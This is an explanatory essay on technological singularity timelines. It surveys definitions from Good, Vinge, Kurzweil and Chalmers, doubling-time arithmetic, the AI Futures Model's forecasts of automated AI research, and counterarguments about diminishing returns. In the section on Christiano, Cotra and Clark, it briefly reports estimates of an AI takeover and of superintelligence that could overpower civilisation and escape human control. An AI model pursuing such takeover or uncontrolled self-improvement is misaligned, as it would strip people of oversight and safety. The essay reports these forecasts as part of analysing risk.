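# Singularity timelines: weighing acceleration in AI progress against the obstacles that could slow it

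## What a singularity date means, and how a rate of progress becomes a date

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. The machines it designed would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers have used "singularity" for the explosion, for the machine that sets it off and for the upheaval afterwards, so two people who name different years may be predicting different events.

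### What Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers mean by the word

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term "singularity" into wide use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the essential event as the creation of an intelligence greater than human, and says he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI is one of his four routes to it. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge chose the word because he thought forecasting would fail beyond that event, "a point where our models must be discarded".

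In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity more broadly, as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects people to go through it by merging with their machines. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. A rate that doubles on a fixed schedule becomes enormous but never infinite, so his date depends on a judgement about how much change is enough. An exponential curve has no natural point where growth turns explosive, and the "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil describes moves when the vertical axis is stretched. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s but put the Singularity around 2045, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* (2005).

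The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between them is what he calls the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines build better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", AI will come, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ will follow soon after that. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

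The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Good's reasoning implies that each machine will be better than the one before it, but not how large the gains will be or how far apart they will come. Ever smaller gains at ever longer intervals would not be an explosion. So if the first superhuman machine failed to build much better ones, the singularity would have happened by Vinge's definition, but the question would remain open by Chalmers's.

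### The milestones that forecasters now date

Most people who publish forecasts today avoid the word "singularity" and predict when machines will have specified abilities. The most detailed definitions are in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates, by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group gives each milestone a plain meaning and a stricter test, which it uses in its calculations.

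| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone codes as productively as the human engineers would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer the AI on its own to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing power, the AI matches the top human researcher's skill at choosing ideas and experiments, and it also qualifies as an Automated Coder |
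| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is as far above the best humans as twice the distance from the median professional to the best | The same 95% of jobs, at that higher level of skill |

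TED-AI is close to Chalmers's AI+. But the group's bar for superintelligence is much lower than his bar for AI++, because twice the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one is far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse. A forecast of superintelligence in the early 2030s is therefore compatible with a forecast of AI++ decades later.

A forecast date can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is also unclear enough that people disagree about whether it already exists. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in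 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, arguing that the model could not yet do useful things people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists other events that people mean by "timelines": some effect in the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, open takeover by AI, and the death of everyone.

A singularity date depends as much on the conditions assumed as on the event being forecast. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. This is a more practical version of Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters". Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely can accept all of the group's estimates and still give a later year.

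### The units of speed

The time horizon is the most common measure of progress in these forecasts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI-testing nonprofit METR updates as new models appear, defines it as the length of task that an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means METR would expect it to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon measures the human's working time, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

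The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A horizon that goes from two hours to four in six months has a doubling time of six months. If the doubling time stays constant, the growth is exponential, and if it keeps shrinking, the growth is superexponential.

A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, into one score. AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August 2026 on the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, and its growth at 15 points a year. The index grows by addition, whereas a time horizon grows by multiplication, so at that rate a gap of 30 points closes in two years. But nobody knows in advance what score an Automated Coder would get.

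Uplift is how much more productive people are with AI help than without it. An engineer with an uplift of 2x does in one day what would otherwise take two. Pace of progress is how fast AI improves relative to a past period or a scenario. At a pace of 2x, one year brings as much improvement as two years at the rate used for comparison. Pace rises much less than uplift, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the same chips to finish the experiment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a pace that AI has raised to 1.7x as far more serious than an employee uplift of 1.7x.

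### Turning a rate into a date

Calculating a date requires a starting point, an endpoint and a rate of progress. Suppose the best AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably, and the endpoint is a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Progress would take 49 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 28 months if it doubles every four.

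The doubling time can change. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take *d*(1 − *b*ⁿ)/(1 − *b*) months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last (*b* = 0.9), the seven doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92, 2.62, 2.36 and 2.13 months, about 21 in all. If each is 10% longer (*b* = 1.1), the total is about 38 months.

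| Doubling time | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 49 | never |
| 4 months, constant | 28 | never |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% longer | 38 | never |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 21 | 40 |

The last three rows look almost alike for the first year. Three doublings take 10.8 months if the doubling time shrinks, 12 if it stays constant and 13.2 if it grows, and measurement error can easily hide a difference of about a month. By the seventh doubling, the gap between the fastest and the slowest is 17 months. Forecasters can therefore agree on all the recent data and still predict dates more than a year apart.

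Some errors also move the date more than others. If the true starting horizon is 32 hours instead of 16, the date moves one doubling earlier, about four months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by seven, because the forecast spans seven doublings. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over seven doublings, that change alone moves the date about ten months earlier.

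### Why the formula reaches infinity

The 40 months in the bottom row follow from the same sum. As the number of doublings grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 4/0.1 = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the endpoint a finite-time singularity, and this is the sense closest to the word's origin. Kurzweil illustrates it with the function 1/*x*, which grows past any limit as *x* approaches zero.

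Chalmers quotes an older version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years. The formula gives the same total with *d* = 2 years and *b* = 0.5.

None of this is a prediction. In the worked example, the twentieth doubling ends in month 35, with a horizon of about 8,400 working years, and the forty-fourth takes little more than a day. Companies need longer than that to train a model, let alone build the chips for it, and Chalmers notes that physical law rules out indefinite growth. A formula fitted to doublings that took several months gives no information about doublings that take a day. The endpoint also depends heavily on the assumed rate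 of shrinkage. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in month 80, compared with month 20 if each is 20% shorter. The date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours moves much less, from month 24 to month 16. METR compared several fits to the early data, from models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential matched much better than a hyperbola, the type of curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date.

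AI Futures Project still prefers a superexponential trend because of what a horizon means. On the natural reading, an AI has a horizon of a given length if you would do better to hire a person for much longer tasks and to use the AI for much shorter ones. If AI one day outperforms people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to bend upwards or jump. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but an infinite horizon means only that people are no longer the better choice at any task length. It does not imply unlimited intelligence, and the argument does not show when the bend would begin.

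### The disputed finish line

The figure of 2,000 hours is a convention. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would take 100 years. Those two answers are ten doublings apart, more than three years of calendar time even at four months each. By April 2026 he had lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes about one and a half doublings. (Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50%, so a forecast on that basis also starts from further back.)

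A deeper objection is that no task length on METR's scale corresponds to replacing a workforce. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. The newsletter Second Thoughts made a similar point in 2025, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR's first paper had projected that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years, and readers took this as a date for AGI. But the tasks were well-defined, technical and free of dealings with other people, so the projection could be right without giving a date for AGI.

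By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had conceded that it was unclear which horizon matches an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, and tracks its excess over 1x because 1x means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The date is less sensitive to this threshold than to the horizon threshold, since raising it to the 32x that the group's full model suggests adds only three or four months. The main uncertainty is now present uplift. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

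Forecasters can also measure progress against a detailed scenario instead of a finish line. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The start of 2027 was about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21/0.65), which moves the start of 2027 to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Any errors in the scenario also affect these dates, and the calculation assumes that the 2025 pace will continue.

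### Three views of the pace

There are three broad views about what to assume in these calculations. Some people expect AI systems to take over more and more of AI research, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates out of control, possibly within a few years. Sceptics expect doublings to take longer before AI can sustain its own acceleration, because good ideas get harder to find and computing power, money and electricity run short. Others hold that AI will spread like earlier technologies, at a speed that depends on firms, laws and habits, so that even a correct date for a capable machine would be a poor guide to when life changes.

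Forecasters disagree about the evidence, including whether progress has sped up, whether AI is the cause, and whether benchmark scores reflect performance in real research. They also disagree about the economics, including whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers, whether those researchers can make up for scarce chips, and how long spending and power supply can keep growing. Governments or companies may also decide to go slower, which can't be predicted from a doubling time.

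## The view that AI will speed up its own development

I. J. Good wrote that the first machine cleverer than people would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, in a passage quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. His argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and he leaves open how anyone would build it. People who expect a singularity soon fill that gap by dividing AI research into writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to pursue, and arguing that AI will take over the work in roughly that order. In their view, an AI that does only the coding helps its makers build the AI that runs the experiments, so the speedup begins well before any machine is superhuman. CSET notes that observers disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is the early part of such a loop.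 Some see it as more mundane, with people still driving the work.

### Code, experiments, ideas

*When AI builds itself* gives figures on how AI has changed each kind of work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The change is largest in coding. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines and not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

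Claude also runs experiments well when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In another test, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

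The evidence is weakest on AI's ability to choose research ideas. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the human's was better. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, so 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The rise is more informative, although it depends on one Claude model grading others.

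Each stage is supposed to shorten the next by removing whatever holds research up at the time. When AI writes the code, researchers can start experiments sooner, until they run out of chips to run them on. After that, choosing better experiments helps, because it gets more progress out of the same chips. Anthropic argues that the loop would compound even if Claude never learned to choose well, since people could spend all their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect a substantial speedup even if AI has little originality. But by Anthropic's own account, this kind of progress depends mostly on tools and resources, and those resources include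 chips, which AI can't produce by writing code.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model puts this argument into equations. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute, as if it had trained the old algorithms on four times as many chips. In the model, more effective compute makes AIs better at coding and gives them better research taste, meaning more skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The feedback then runs in a circle:

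1. At its current level of effective compute, a company has AIs that can do some of the coding and have some degree of research taste.
2. The combined coding work of people and AIs, together with the chips set aside for experiments, determines how many experiments the company completes. Research taste determines how much it gains from each.
3. Those gains make the algorithms more efficient, but each further improvement takes more research than the last, because ideas get harder to find.
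4. More efficient algorithms, multiplied by a growing supply of training chips, raise effective compute, and the circle starts again with more capable AIs.

The forecasters must also estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They originally did this by extending METR's time-horizon trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods, based on coding uplift and AI company revenue, and were surprised that all three gave quite similar dates.

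The AI Futures Project divides its simulated future into stages. Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI mainly speeds up the writing of code. The time from then to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are scarce, how good the AIs' research taste already is, and how quickly it improves. After the SAR arrives, people no longer contribute to the research and the intelligence explosion can begin.

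By then, better coding hardly matters, because the company already has more code than its chips can test. An explosion without extra chips therefore depends on taste. If the AIs' taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". If ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, progress slows until the company has more computing power.

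The simulations produce both outcomes, and even people who expect near dates treat a runaway as uncertain. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. He reasoned that the model omits AI that designs and manufactures chips, and that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In August 2026 the group added training runs to the model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A better algorithm doesn't improve AI abilities until someone trains a new AI with it.

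### Why a 1.7x pace is a larger claim than 1.7x uplift

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x speedup due to AI from these estimates, which matches 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

A hypothetical example shows why they regard this as much more than a 1.7x uplift in employee productivity. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from adding chips and half from better algorithms, and that with a fixed number of chips for experiments, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. If every employee becomes 1.7 times as productive, algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast (√1.7 ≈ 1.3), and overall progress speeds up by only 1.15x. To speed up overall progress by 1.7x, algorithms would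 have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take nearly six times the labour (2.4² ≈ 5.8).

The true shares are uncertain, but the two claims keep the same order whenever labour is only one of several inputs. By the same arithmetic, the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would multiply the pace by 1.5. A pace of 1.7x in the autumn is therefore roughly consistent with their reports, even if they were exaggerating somewhat.

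But it was far from what the model predicted. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose settings were the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. On this measure, events were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Six routes to a date

The November update used several methods to forecast when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR | Does it assume further acceleration? |
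|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | No |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Late 2027 | No |
| Software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | In part: each point adds a larger factor than the last |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
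| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the observed speedup | February 2027 | Yes |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It assumes progress continues at its recent pace, which is faster than the historical rate, and estimates when AI would match the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. The estimate is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. Further help from AI would make the date earlier.

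The labour-uplift method extends the trend in how much more productive people say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028, the latest of the six dates. Lifland and colleagues think this could be too late, because an exponential may understate future growth, or too early, because people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The third method uses a chart from Anthropic that shows what share of the company's research and development tasks AI has automated, and to what degree. If the trend continues, SAR would arrive in late 2027. This method also leaves out any speedup from that automation.

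The fourth method relates uplift to Epoch AI's capability index. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the index has recently multiplied uplift by a larger factor than the point before, and they extend that rise in a straight line. If the self-reported uplift figures are accurate, the projected date for SAR is December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier, the whole speedup happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the projected date is July.

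Davidson, who studies software intelligence explosions, has a toy model that gives superintelligence in about a year, which puts SAR some time in 2027. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the idea behind such models. Soon after AI can do all of AI research, its developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would jump, and because it would come from software, manufacturing would not slow it. It would keep accelerating if the gains from better AI researchers outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The one-year figure estimates how long a software-only singularity would take if one happened, so it isn't evidence that one will.

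The last method keeps the AI Futures Model as it was in August and discards every simulation in which AI is not speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027, three months later. The research-taste method gives a later date, partly because the AI Futures Model includes further automation and partly because AI in the median remaining run already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the typical run that met the November condition had accelerated more steeply than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those six months.

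The February date is the least reliable. If the most aggressive forecaster gave the observed speedup less than a 4% chance, the filter keeps only a small, unusual group of simulations. If the model is missing something, those simulations may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecasting error but reached no strong conclusion.

The extrapolations are a better argument for near dates, because three of them assume no further acceleration and still reach SAR by mid-2028. Even someone who doubts that a runaway will ever happen has to explain why these trends would break within two years. However, the extrapolations are not independent of each other. The research-taste method relies on METR's estimate for a single company, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind that estimate from the public version. METR's range is 1.3x to 3x.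 At 1.3x, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, and most of the surprise would disappear.

The update forecasts that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and all its authors agree. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, who shares much of their outlook, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks METR mostly confirmed what staff at the companies had been saying for months, so anyone who had believed them had less reason to change their forecast in November.

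### Christiano, Cotra and Clark

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made modern chatbots possible. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives his forecasts in a personal capacity. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

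His main reason is that as companies automate AI research, the amount and quality of the labour going into it both rise quickly. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), two developments in the preceding two months had changed his view. One was evidence from METR and Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled over the past 6–12 months, "even including the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks". This is a strong reply to people who expect those obstacles to stop the acceleration, because the pace doubled despite them. The obstacles could still get worse as AI does more of the work.

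Christiano also pointed to how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science. In his second Hinton Lecture, part of a public series on AI safety in Toronto, he argued that the surge of AI results in mathematics during October surpassed the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his answer that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, but also attracts much more attention and money. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years, though he accepted that it can't continue at this pace forever. The mathematics results are good evidence that AI can go from assistant to leading contributor very quickly. They are weaker evidence about how fast this would happen in machine learning, because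 a mathematician can check a proof without training anything, while a machine learning idea usually has to be tested on expensive chips.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that any number for the chance of an AI takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable past event from which to calculate it.

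Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She expects AI that comes out of such a feedback loop to be able to quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation. Mother Jones, which quoted her in November 2026, also reported that she thought the debate most urgently needed much more and better concrete evidence. The magazine noted that these forecasters form a small circle and that Cotra and Christiano are married. Their forecasts and the AI Futures Project's all followed the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in the rate at which its own models were improving.

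Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, which is closer to SAR than to superintelligence. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and called it a reluctant view because the implications are so large. He put the chance by 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

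Clark based his case on public benchmarks. The best score on SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The best score on CORE-Bench, which asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers, had reached 95.5%. The best systems still scored only about half as well as people at fine-tuning other AI models. He thought most AI research was "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as debugging and adjusting settings, which AI already did well. He was unsure whether AI could be creative, since no AI had come up with anything like the transformer.

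By October he thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) traces the change to mathematical results that looked creative and to TasteVal, a new test of research taste in which AI models propose experiments and interpret the results for eight research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts using less than half the computing for experiments, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

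The test addresses only part of Clark's question. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), the models did not have to choose which problems were worth studying or train a new AI, and the quality of their final results was doubling only every 14.6 months. Clark nevertheless went further in *Import AI 477* (2026). Introducing a lecture he had given to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He was using the word for a process that has already begun, whereas Vinge's singularity is the moment when an intelligence greater than human exists.

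### Where its supporters think the case is weakest

The whole argument depends on AI acquiring research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it. If more chips and data aren't enough, progress would level off until somebody found a new approach, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far improved along the same kind of curve, including seemingly human skills such as explaining jokes. That is reasonable evidence, but it comes from skills that people can grade. It may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth starting, so there is less to train on and less to measure.

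The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge that only some of their model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive estimates. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not much trust the model's date for automated coding, and that he trusted its estimate of the speed of an intelligence explosion even less. He used it because he trusted no other method more. He was unconvinced by most supposed limits of current AI, but he found two plausible: continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning while doing a job, and data efficiency, since AI needs far more examples than a person does. Lifland also worried about data, because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. If AI-generated training data proves a poor substitute for real data, he expects the forecast dates to move later.

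Anthropic also concedes that the supply of energy and chips, or how fast companies can expand the electricity grid, may limit the pace of AI development, even if the AI has excellent research taste.

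## The view that limits will slow progress before a runaway

Many forecasters agree that AI is speeding up AI research but doubt that the speedup can sustain itself for long. They expect the scarcest input, such as chips, data or good ideas, to limit overall progress, and they forecast full automation in the 2030s, the 2040s or later. The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This argument predates language models, and its best-known early version was a reply to Kurzweil.

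### Kurzweil and the complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast rests on his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress feeds on itself, because people use each generation of tools to build the next and success attracts more money and effort. In his account, any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Before growth stops for good, somebody finds another method and a new curve begins.

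Kurzweil's main example was computing. He plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, and counted five successive methods: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time shrank from three years between 1910 and 1950 to one year by 2001. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and another method to take over. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A rate that doubles every decade gives just under 15,000. His figure is higher because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up.

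The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Ray Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster computers are no use without smarter software, which nobody knew how to write. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises the argument, developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045. Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so their understanding grows more slowly. Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain wouldn't avoid this problem, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. They also thought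 that scientific breakthroughs come at irregular, unpredictable times, so progress doesn't follow a smooth curve.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the later book's arguments. He was more persuasive in arguing that most of the brain's complexity must come from learning, because its basic design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He was also right that software improves quickly. One planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

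Allen and Greaves were wrong about the need to understand the brain. Robert Wright, who wrote a book on AI, told Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that engineers turned out not to need that knowledge. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, which amounts to building AI from scratch. Allen and Greaves had dismissed that approach because AI programs had always been brittle outside their speciality. Kurzweil was also wrong to expect brain research to show the way, but his remark that the complexity comes from learning has held up very well. His forecast about chips was broadly right too. As it became slower and more expensive to shrink transistors, AI moved to chips that do many calculations in parallel. But computing has not kept doubling in value for money every year.

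Of Allen's arguments, the one that progress is irregular has held up best. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Kurzweil could fairly describe this as one S-curve following another. But the timing of each shift depends on when somebody finds the next idea. Forecasters can't use a law that averages over a century to predict whether the next shift will come in six months or ten years, and a forecast for 2028 depends heavily on the answer.

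### Chalmers on what could stop an explosion

Allen and Greaves mostly argued about when machines would match people. Chalmers had asked in 2010 what could stop progress after that point. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out that Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

The most important obstacle in this dispute is diminishing returns. Chalmers's argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how this could fail, for example if a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would be better than its maker, as Good said, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point.

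Naam made a more pessimistic version of the argument in an early post that the writer Gwern quotes. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (√2 ≈ 1.4), or 70% of its own level. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that progress depends only on the designer's intelligence. People have built steadily better AIs without becoming more intelligent, by adding researchers, years and chips. An AI could also start from its own design and run many copies of itself at once. The squared difficulty would make each step take more resources, but wouldn't necessarily stop the process.

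Chalmers also considered whether human intelligence might already be at or near the maximum possible, or whether people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He found such limits implausible, and later results have supported him, at least in particular fields. Naam, who doubts a runaway, counts chess, Go and now parts of mathematics as narrow superintelligence, and cites OpenAI's AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

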